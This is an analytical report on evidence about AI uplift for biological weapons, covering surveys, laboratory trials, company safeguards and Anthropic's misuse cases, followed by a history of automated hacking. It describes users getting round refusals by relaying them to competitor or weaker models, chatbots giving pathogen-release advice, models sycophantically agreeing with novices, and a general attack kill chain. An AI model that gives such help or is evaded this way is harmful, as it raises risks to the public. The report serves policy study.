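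The survey also covered safeguards, but in a different scenario, in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk in that scenario at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4%, close to the ordinary level, if AI companies prevented users from getting round their models' refusals and the law required DNA suppliers to check their customers and orders. Over ten years, on the same assumptions as before, the risk would be about 12% without these safeguards and 4% with them. The first measure also included keeping the weights of the most capable models closed, according to the institute's memo on the survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*.

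The experts oddly gave this scenario a lower figure than the one about the VCT, even though a world where half of untrained people can make influenza sounds far more dangerous than one where a model does well in a virology test. Perhaps they took the test score as a sign of much broader abilities, or perhaps nobody can estimate such small risks precisely enough for the difference to mean anything.

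The low estimate also depended on measures that governments had not adopted. Transformer reported that, as of February 2026, nobody in the United States was legally required to screen DNA orders, because officials had missed the deadline for a new framework. Companies were still publishing the weights of capable models.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti, who co-wrote the survey, tried to show where such numbers might come from. He considered only lone attackers and very small groups. His model starts with the number of people at each level of training. It then estimates how many could make a virus and carry out a plan without being stopped, how many would try in a given year, and how often an attempt would start an epidemic.

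Righetti put the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15%. He then supposed that AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped plan the attack. In this scenario, the number of capable people rose about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly risk rose about sevenfold, to 1.0%. The risk grew more slowly than the number of people because he assumed that biologists with doctorates were more likely to try than the graduates AI had helped. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work estimated a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

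Righetti's estimates are very uncertain. His 90% range without AI help ran from 0.02% to 1.4%, so its upper end was higher than his central estimate with AI help. The model is more useful for showing what people disagree about than for estimating the risk. Someone who thinks hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic can lower that figure and see the estimated risk fall in proportion.

### Safeguards without proof

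Anthropic's safety policy sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company has promised stronger safeguards. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. The safeguards apply if a model reaches the threshold or if Anthropic cannot establish that the model is well below it.

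In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had clearly ruled out the need for them with every earlier model, including its previous one, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but could no longer do so with Opus 4. The company had not determined that Opus 4 needed the safeguards, and said it might remove them if further tests were reassuring.

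The safeguards include separate AI programs that check users' requests and Claude's answers, and block a narrow range of information about weapons. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for ways past them. It aims to prevent extended help with the successive stages of making a weapon, not to hide single facts that are widely available. More than 100 other controls protect the model's weights from theft. One limits how fast data can leave the company's computers. The weights are so large that copying them over a slow connection would give staff time to notice the theft.

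Ho and Berg found it hard to judge the evidence behind the decision. In one of Anthropic's trials, for example, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with only the internet scored 25% on average. The company's threshold for significant extra risk was five times that score, or 125%. The scale may have gone above 100%, but Anthropic had not published it or the marking scheme. Publishing some of these details could help an attacker, but publishing the range of possible scores seems unlikely to.

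OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and run programs for its user. OpenAI classed it as "High" for biological and chemical risk, which it defines as being able to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the product could do this. But its previous models had been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that a series of improvements could take a model across even if each looked minor. Comparing each release only with the previous one could miss such a gradual increase in risk.

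The VCT contributed little to this decision. SecureBio tried ChatGPT agent on 15 VCT questions that o3 usually got wrong, and the agent got them wrong too. It was better than o3 at finding information in obscure publications. On ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

OpenAI also had seven biosafety and biosecurity experts test a version of the model that did not refuse requests, for three to five hours each. They thought it would help beginners less than it would help graduate students, or researchers from neighbouring fields with laboratory experience. They thought an undergraduate would still need practical skill and judgement, and that some of the model's mistakes could set even a fairly experienced person back by months. They were more worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

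Press coverage left out some of this caution. Fortune (2025) correctly reported that this was OpenAI's first product in the "High" class, but added that the model could therefore give novices meaningful help, which OpenAI had said it could not establish. In August, OpenAI put the reasoning version of GPT-5 in the same class, with the same caveat.

People who suspected AI companies of exaggerating danger could see these announcements as more advertising, but the companies also accepted some disadvantages. Anthropic's filters use extra computing power and sometimes block harmless questions. Ho and Berg thought companies might even have an incentive to stay silent, because a company that finds a dangerous ability in its own model has to act on it.

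### Two RAND authors against tacit knowledge

In 2024 a RAND trial found that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, also writing for RAND, reached the opposite conclusion about newer models. They posted a first version of their paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, in June 2025, and RAND published it on 31 December. It appeared in a series for individual experts' views, so it did not officially change RAND's position.

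Brent and McKelvey thought safety assessments relied too heavily on tacit knowledge and created a false sense of security. Their main historical example was a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also looked at past efforts to write down how scientists produce infectious viruses. From these cases they listed what people need to complete a technical project, and argued that a language model can put these into words.

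They then questioned three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1, about producing live poliovirus. They judged the models' guidance accurate and concluded that such models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. If they were right, Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their safeguards one model generation too late.

Their evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The bomb-maker's case shows that a determined person can learn difficult chemistry from written instructions, but sceptics had mostly accepted this. Richard Danzig had already contrasted chemistry with biology in this respect after studying Aum Shinrikyo. The poliovirus conversations are more relevant, but no novice tried the models' advice in a laboratory. The paper does show that practical guidance on a difficult virological task could be put into words, as the VCT results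 also suggest.

### What a high score leaves open

Some supporters of the VCT made much stronger claims about risk than the survey's experts had. In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and his co-author Laura Hiscott wrote that public models with such skills increased biological risk "by orders of magnitude". They reasoned that only a few hundred people had trained in the top virology programmes, while hundreds of millions could now use an AI virologist. This treats access to a model that does well on the test as equivalent to being a virologist. "Orders of magnitude" implies at least a hundredfold increase, whereas the median expert in the survey had predicted a fivefold one and Righetti's model had given a sevenfold one.

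Others doubted that even an excellent score meant much. By May 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on the VCT, according to the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. In the same article, Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, warned against assuming that making a virus is as simple as putting genetic material into cells. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley pointed out that people who need a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad.

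Her objection fits the VCT results well. A model that scores 61% still gets about two in five questions wrong, and a novice has no good way of knowing which ones. A virologist might get more of them wrong but would be better at recognising a poor suggestion. The objection is weaker against someone patient, who can ask for another suggestion when one fails. Each failure uses up time and materials, but that may only delay a determined attacker.

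Ho and Berg argued that a model that does badly on such a test probably adds little risk, but that the meaning of a good score is unclear, because real projects involve complications that no list of questions includes. A would-be attacker also needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed, though many people already work in one. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which still used the VCT in November 2026, likewise described it as a measure of relevant knowledge and not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. The laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) also suggested that such tests may overestimate how much models help with physical work.

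Ho and Berg concluded that the companies' tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards, because the tests made the danger plausible and nobody had a better way to rule it out. A sceptic could accept all their criticisms of the evidence and still disagree with the decision.

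Only some companies were making that decision. Four of the eight developers whose reports Ho and Berg examined (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published no evidence that they had tested their models for biological risk. xAI had seen the VCT results and promised in February 2025 to add safeguards for virology. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model scored 38.6% on the VCT, according to eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns*, though R1 could not process images and so probably answered only the text questions. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins told TIME it made no sense that the most virtuous companies spent time and money on this work while others did not have to. He wanted the law to require such tests before any new model came out.

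## Biology in 2026: a laboratory trial, new alarms and divided experts

By the start of 2026, AI models could answer practical questions about virology better than most virologists, but nobody had tested on a large scale whether they helped untrained people do laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, published the first such test in February. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that novices with AI models were no more likely to finish the main laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet. This was the sceptics' best evidence so far, but a new series of alarms began within two months.

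### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the separate filters that companies use to block dangerous answers. This avoided one weakness of RAND's 2024 trial, in which users went back to Google when a model refused to answer.

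The tasks imitated the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but participants worked with a harmless virus. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training but no instructions, so they had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. They had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025 and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

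Four of the participants with AI models (5.2%) and five of those without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks.

### How much nine successes can show

If two more people with AI models had finished, their group would have done better than the internet group. The researchers had expected far more successes, about 19% with the internet and 40% with AI models, and had chosen the number of participants to detect a gap of that size. The tasks were much harder than their pilot tests had suggested.

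With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that if AI models doubled a beginner's odds of finishing, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial like theirs would detect the effect only 36% of the time. If the models tripled the odds, raising the success rate to about 17%, it would detect the effect 73% of the time. Five people in the internet group finished, so about 13 in the AI group would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant. The result is therefore good evidence against the large benefit the researchers had planned for, but weak evidence against a modest one.

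The secondary measures mostly favoured the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed the step in 21 of the 22 comparisons.

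That last figure overstates the difference because the steps were sequential, so a few extra people getting started would raise the numbers at several later steps. The researchers also combined results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the result is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* fairly described the trend as positive but not statistically significant.

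### YouTube and the wrong DNA

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped them. Participants who used the models more were not more successful at growing cells.

These findings fit the argument from tacit knowledge, since a video can show a movement that text describes poorly. The success rates support it less well. The researchers had expected novices to find growing cells hard, because people normally learn from a mentor how to keep cells free of contamination and how to judge by eye whether they are healthy. But more than half of the internet group succeeded without a mentor or an AI model, so at least some of what experts called tacit knowledge was already available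 to anyone with a laboratory and enough time to watch videos.

Participants had more trouble assembling DNA, partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. These mistakes concerned information that people can write down, and later models may make fewer of them. The sceptics' reassurance therefore depends partly on faults in the models of mid-2025.

The trial may also have understated what AI could do for a determined person. Participants had only four hours of training with the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment can help a model diagnose the problem. In other ways the trial was easier than real life. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one project, so finishing them did not show that a participant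 could make a dangerous virus alone.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, partly funded the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. These companies would presumably welcome a reassuring result, but the researchers had registered their main measure in advance, and funders had no authority over the design.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, that the trial had cost $1.9 million and taken a team of four more than a year. Companies released four new frontier models while it was running. Righetti proposed repeating such trials about twice a year, since a company usually has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. This would work for models that companies can restrict after release, but not for open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

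### Experts who expected more

Before anyone knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Most expected too much from both the novices and AI.

| Median forecast of who would finish the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
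| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. Superforecasters came closest, but the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance.

Virologists overestimated what beginners could do by more than anyone else, perhaps because they had forgotten how much they once had to learn. Their error is the most surprising because much of the scepticism about AI rests on what people with laboratory experience say about how hard the work is. On these medians, though, the virologists expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double.

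The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. These figures are more mixed than the institute's statement that most of the forecasters slightly lowered their estimate.

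Many people therefore thought they had learned only a little about the danger from the trial. They would have taken a positive result more seriously. When the institute asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% of people with AI models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without, their median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7%. They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. However, forecasters had expected AI progress on the Virology Capabilities Test at least five years too late, so they have erred in both directions on AI in biology.

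### Newer models, mostly on paper

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary published in March, called Active Site's trial one of the two most rigorous attempts yet to base the debate on experiments. But the models used in the trial were already old, and most published tests of newer models involved written work.

Those tests found larger benefits, especially for trained people. Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates scored roughly twice as high on a written virus-reconstruction task with its Claude Opus 4.5 model as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial with 33 people, published with the safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, plans by biologists with AI models scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for plans by those without. Unlike the differences in the 2024 trials by RAND and OpenAI, this one was statistically significant. Anthropic judged, however, that even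 the best plan would not fully work.

Expert testers who tried to get dangerous help from Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 found a similar pattern, according to Transformer. The models generally sped up research for experts, who can ignore bad advice. But they confused novices because they left out details, showed poor strategic judgement and agreed too readily with users' suggestions. Companies were reportedly paying for further laboratory trials, but had not published any trial of 2026 models on the scale of Active Site's.

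### The April transcripts

In April the *New York Times* described more than a dozen conversations about biological weapons between scientists and chatbots. Some of the scientists had tested models for AI companies. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who had filled the test tubes for the White House demonstration in 2023, supplied several of the conversations.

According to The Star, which carried the article, an AI company hired David Relman in 2025 to test a chatbot before its release. Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, had advised the federal government on biological threats. One evening the chatbot explained how to make a notorious pathogen resist treatment and suggested how to release it where many people would be exposed. Relman said it had answered questions he had not thought to ask, and he was shaken enough to go for a walk. The company added some safeguards, which he considered insufficient.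 A confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the company.

A Google product gave an anonymous scientist in the Midwest 8,000 words of instructions for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic. The scientist said the instructions were not entirely accurate but could still have been a significant help. Google replied that its newest models would no longer answer such a request. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all said the conversations lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety manager at Anthropic, distinguished plausible text from what a person would need to act on it.

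The newspaper asked seven specialists to read the transcripts. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University found some of the ideas for spreading an infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, an expert on biological weapons, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists, who often have more trouble turning a virus into a weapon than making it. Active Site's trial could not have measured this possible danger, because it ended once people had made a harmless virus.

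Like the MIT class of 2023, the transcripts are limited as evidence of uplift because nobody compared the chatbots with a search engine. The people asking the questions were also experts who had chosen their most worrying examples. The transcripts do show that safeguards on public models failed in 2026, three years after companies began promising them. They also show that chatbots provided plans as well as facts, and plans are harder to dismiss as something anyone could look up.

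The same article reported that in 2025 police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor whom they accused of preparing a toxin for an Islamic State attack. An investigator said the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI search. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information that was already online. If the accusation is true, the case shows that would-be attackers have started to use chatbots, but not that chatbots made them more capable. As a doctor, the suspect was also not a complete novice.

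### The June letter and a gap everyone could see

In June the heads of AI companies addressed the supply of synthetic DNA in an open letter. Specialists had worried about this supply long before chatbots existed. According to Transformer, scientists in 2017 rebuilt horsepox, a virus harmless to people but related to smallpox, from DNA they bought for about $100,000. Their work showed that a sufficiently skilled buyer could get a virus without handling a natural sample.

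American law still did not require DNA suppliers to check their orders and customers, and by August 2026 officials were a year late with the new policy President Trump had ordered. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 to make the checks compulsory. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that they had used AI to design thousands of variants of known toxins that suppliers' screening software failed to recognise, and had then helped to fix the software.

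AI companies had an obvious interest in drawing attention to DNA suppliers, since rules for another industry would burden them little. But sceptics such as Dean Ball had also preferred regulating those suppliers to regulating AI models. Because people on both sides of the AI dispute could support such rules, that dispute does not easily explain the government's delay.

### Viruses that a model designed

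On 6 August the journal *Science* published an experiment in which scientists used AI to design the complete genetic material of new viruses. The team, at the Arc Institute in California, used a biological design tool called Evo, which learns patterns in DNA much as a language model learns patterns in text. Zimmer (2026) reported in the *New York Times* that Evo proposed about 700,000 versions of a virus that infects only bacteria. The scientists picked 285 to make, and 16 worked. Some multiplied faster than the natural virus.

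The viruses were no danger to people. The team had left viruses that infect humans out of Evo's training data, along with similar viruses of other animals, plants and fungi. The new viruses were more than 90% similar to known ones, according to Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*, and Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford, told Zimmer that they relied on the same underlying biology. Scientists had studied the original virus for almost a century, and nobody had shown that the method would work as well for less familiar ones.

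Still, the experiment went further than the one in 2022, in which a drug-discovery model proposed nerve agents but nobody tested its predictions. The Arc Institute's team made and tested its designs, and about one in 18 of the selected ones worked. That rate is useful to a laboratory that can make hundreds of candidates, but it might not be to somebody working in a garage.

Hanke praised the team's precautions but noted that nobody had told the team which ones to take. A new federal policy on dangerous research did not prohibit work done only on computers unless it involved an "entity of concern". Hanke saw no agreed way to decide whether a virus that had never existed counted as one.

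Evo's users were experts, and the model could not explain its results to a beginner. By the summer, however, companies were connecting language models to such specialised tools. In July the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warned that the combination might have abilities that tests of either one alone would miss. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reported that researchers at RAND were studying how AI agents, which carry out long tasks for their users, might reduce the expertise needed to make a biological weapon. Steph Guerra, who spoke for that work, wanted governments to fund large new biological datasets but restrict the most dangerous parts to legitimate scientists.

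This would be a change for biology, where scientists often publish their data for everyone. It would also be hard to apply to tools and data that people have already downloaded.

### Anthropic's five cases

On 10 September Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that might support biological weapons. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) said that, to the company's knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries.

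The first case began in May, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for work at a military research institute. The project aimed to make a mosquito-borne virus spread better and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a service that gave dozens of biologists access to Claude from countries where the company does not sell it. When Claude refused a question, the service passed it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

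In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on Anthropic's better models would have blocked the work, so the researcher used two weak models, which the company judged had provided mainly clerical help. In the third, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to write a complete grant application for research on how the virus family that includes smallpox evades the immune system. The last two cases involved toxins that can serve as medicines or poisons. In one of them, the researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions of the substances vague in official progress reports.

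Anthropic did not accuse any of these people of planning harm, and it wrote that the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat. A separate search covering 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions had found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company's main concern was that state-linked scientists wanted its models enough to get round its controls.

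Some people described the cases in stronger terms than Anthropic did. Volz reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who had read the findings before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. Jacob Klein, who leads the Anthropic team responsible, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone had meant to turn the research into a weapon. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina described the people involved as "already trying to use AI to do harm", which also goes beyond what Anthropic had claimed. But she and her colleague Claire Dillavou stressed that AI had only helped people gather knowledge faster, and that someone would still have to grow and handle the pathogens.

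Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research in California, thought Anthropic had been too dramatic. He told *Science* that many, perhaps all, of the experiments were basic research. According to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, a Greek news report on the dispute, he explained that scientists often study mutations already seen in nature and may put them into a test virus to learn what they do. Such work can help people recognise a dangerous strain early. Andersen also worried that private companies could now decide which research was too dangerous and shut it down.

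Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned for years against experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, replied that honest scientists do not hide who they are. The concealment is weaker evidence than he suggests, because Anthropic does not serve the countries concerned, and any scientist there who wanted to use Claude, even to study wheat, would have had to disguise their location. The request for vague progress reports is harder to explain, though scientists sometimes have commercial or political reasons for secrecy.

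Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, thought nobody could tell from the published details whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. An outsider would need to know about the scientists' earlier publications, institutions and funding. Anthropic had understandably withheld this information, because naming innocent people might endanger them. As in 2023, the public largely had to trust the company's judgement.

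Filters had stopped or limited the work in the first two cases but not in the other three. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities was to check who the users were. This may be right, but such checks would also give AI companies more of the power that worried Andersen.

### From novices to trained people

The best-known warnings of 2023 were about people without training, but by 2026 many specialists were more concerned about people who already had some. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer shared this view, and thought a disgruntled virologist with AI was more likely to succeed than a random person with the same aim. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on a forum about effective charity, argued that Active Site had measured the wrong group, because AI would make experts dangerous before it made novices dangerous.

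Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai hospital in New York who had worked in a Defense Department laboratory, was sceptical about amateurs but worried about what experienced people might do with AI. He compared a virus to a fine Swiss watch, and asked whether a do-it-yourself enthusiast could take one apart and put it back together. Marc Eloit, a retired virologist from the Institut Pasteur, said that as far as he knew, scientists could have done everything in Anthropic's cases without AI. He accepted that AI made the methods accessible to more people, and thought there was a real risk that it would discover new ways to make viruses more harmful.

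Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the *New York Times* that current chatbots had not transformed the threat from biological weapons, but that models specialised in biological research might. He also worried about governments, because the United States, Russia and China had begun to accuse one another of running weapons programmes, which he said they had not done ten years earlier.

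On the other side, Esvelt was worried because AI was speeding up advanced biology while America depended on foreign suppliers for medicines and Americans trusted their health institutions less. Wain-Hobson quoted him as saying, however, that none of Anthropic's cases was evidence of an imminent attack. Esvelt wanted companies to remove much more biological information from their public models and share it only with approved users. Relman agreed that existing safeguards were too weak. He also saw a "massive collective-action problem" that no company or country could solve alone.

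These positions were closer than the headlines suggested. Palacios and Endy did not rule out that AI could eventually matter, nor did Esvelt claim that a chatbot could guide just anyone to a pandemic. They disagreed mainly about how much to restrict now, when the clearest danger still came from future models or from already skilled people using AI. Restrictions would also hamper scientists who use the same models to develop drugs and vaccines. The physician Céline Gounder, who wrote that she was "very, very worried", put more of the blame on the law. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, pointed out that Anthropic had acted voluntarily, with no legal safeguards requiring it to.

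The concern about experts is plausible but has less experimental support than the doubts about novices. The trials with biologists measured written plans, and nobody had published a large laboratory trial with trained people. Righetti thought such trials were essential but much harder to run. Skilled biologists are difficult to recruit, success at new research is hard to define, and a realistic test might be dangerous. Sceptics could reasonably ask for better evidence about experts, as they had about novices in 2023.

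*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) described an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security specialists, in which the chief concern was still that AI would help less-skilled groups and states. Seventy per cent believed that AI meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would do so within two to three years. The figure combines people who thought the danger had arrived with people who expected it soon, and the respondents were specialists in security rather than biology. Dario Amodei had also put the danger two to three years away when he spoke to the Senate in 2023.

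### Washington hires again

The White House had about 30 people working on biological security at the end of President Biden's term. Under President Trump the team shrank until, at times, nobody worked on the subject full-time, three former officials told the *Washington Post*. The Post's article, which the Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted in August 2026 as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, described the replacements as a small, changing group that had included a junior fellow without a security clearance and a part-timer from RAND. The administration also emptied the White House's pandemic office and closed a health-security unit of the National Security Council.

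Officials began to change course in 2026. They revived the pandemic office in the spring, when Ebola was spreading in Africa. They also became more willing to oversee new AI models before release, because some models could break into computer networks. OpenAI briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks. The White House was reportedly starting a joint effort between its cybersecurity office and a senior health official. The White House told the newspaper that it was strengthening Biden's DNA policy, which it called inadequate.

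Paul Friedrichs, a retired general, said the cuts had "unquestionably" left the country less prepared. He had a stake in the matter, because the pandemic office he had led under Biden was among those affected, but the missed deadline on DNA supports his claim. Crystal Grant of the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think-tank in Washington, thought the worst dangers were still some way off, which left time to prepare. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins, who had called in 2025 for compulsory testing, still wanted the government to review the most powerful models, which companies and officials were doing by voluntary agreement.

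### Where the companies drew the line

AI companies had meanwhile become less sure that their models were safe. In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with the level of protection it had introduced for Opus 4, but admitted that it did not know how its test results translated into the real world.

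Anthropic's earlier safeguards aimed mainly to stop novices from reproducing known weapons. Its risk assessments came to treat the production of what it called novel chemical and biological weapons as a separate danger, mostly involving more skilled people. Tests of its 2025 models had clearly shown that they could not give such people meaningful help with dangerous research. By September 2026 Anthropic could no longer say this of its newest models. It had released Claude Fable 5 with filters that covered a much wider range of biology, then loosened them in August after scientists complained that they blocked legitimate work.

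That autumn Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its threshold for known weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold for new ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed with that judgement but doubted that the company's tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

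## Automated hacking from 2016 to 2024: demonstrations and doubts

Researchers can test automated hacking far more safely than bioterrorism. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, staged a large public test in 2016, but security specialists still disagreed at the end of 2024 about what such demonstrations meant.

Part of the trouble was that "AI hacking" covers several jobs. Finding a vulnerability means spotting a flaw in a system. Writing an exploit means working out a reliable way to get in through that flaw. Running an attack means choosing a target, getting in unseen, finding what is valuable and taking it. In a report on automated cyber operations, the Center for a New American Security (2025) wrote that sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of labour. A sceptic could therefore accept that machines were good at finding flaws and still doubt that they could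 run an attack.

### Mayhem against machines and people

DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge was a hacking contest that only machines could enter. David Brumley, who led the winning team, recalled in an article for the computing association USENIX (2018) that more than 100 American groups registered and DARPA narrowed them to seven. The final took place in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016 and lasted just over nine hours. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* records 96 rounds and nearly $4 million in prizes.

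Each system received programs it had never seen. Without human help, it had to find their flaws, repair its own copies and prove that it could exploit the copies its rivals were defending. It also had to keep its programs running, because the organisers multiplied the rest of its score by a measure of availability. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won $2 million with 270,042 points, despite what Communications of the ACM called an availability crisis in the middle of the game. It finished less than 11% ahead of the last-placed machine.

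Mayhem then became the first machine to play in the contest for human hackers at DEF CON, a security conference held in the same city. It came last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555. But it finished less than 2% behind the team above it, and the organisers, LegitBS (2016), wrote that it had pulled ahead of human teams many times. They had changed the game considerably that year so that a machine could take part, which presumably helped Mayhem. According to IEEE Spectrum, nobody had expected a machine to win.

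In its announcement of the result, DARPA (2016) quoted Mike Walker, who ran the contest, calling it "clear proof of principle" that machines could defend computers at great speed and on a large scale. The claim was reasonable for finding flaws, repairing them and writing exploits, at least on the simplified operating system that DARPA had built for the contest. The contest did not test other parts of an attack, such as choosing a victim, deceiving people or hiding. Mayhem also relied mostly on fuzzing and mathematical analysis of programs, and little on machine learning, so its success showed how much hackers could automate without modern AI.

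### What machine learning would add

*Automating Cyber Attacks* (Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues, 2020), from the Georgetown centre CSET, took up this point by comparing what hackers could already automate with what machine learning might add. It went through the "kill chain", a standard list of the steps in an attack.

| Step | What attackers could already automate | What machine learning might add |
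|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Scanning devices across the internet | Picking out the people who are easiest to deceive |
| Finding a flaw and preparing an exploit | Reusing thousands of known exploits; people still wrote the new ones | Better searches for unknown flaws |
| Getting in | Sending messages in bulk; people still wrote most of the tailored ones | Convincing personal messages and imitated voices |
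| Staying in contact with an infected computer | Disguising messages as ordinary traffic | More realistic disguises |
| Moving through the network | Copying malicious code from machine to machine | Choosing a route strategically, as a skilled person would |
| Stealing or sabotaging | Copying files, or switching off power | More precisely timed sabotage |

Buchanan and his co-authors did not expect most attackers to use machine learning. They thought hackers would adopt it only if it was simpler, cheaper or more effective than existing tools, which already worked very well. NotPetya, a Russian attack in 2017, did billions of dollars of damage without any machine learning. In 2015 Russian hackers cut off power in Ukraine by clicking through the controls by hand. A year later they used a program that could find the controls and switch them off by itself, but it relied on ordinary automation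 rather than machine learning.

The CSET team also saw practical obstacles. Machine learning needs data, but an attacker who wants data on a company's normal internal traffic must usually break in first, and may no longer need it once inside. Machine learning experts were rarer than skilled hackers, and people with both skills were rarer still. For these reasons, Buchanan and colleagues thought that rich and powerful states had the most to gain. They considered the question of whether AI would favour attackers or defenders far too broad, since the advantage would usually go to whoever used the tools best.

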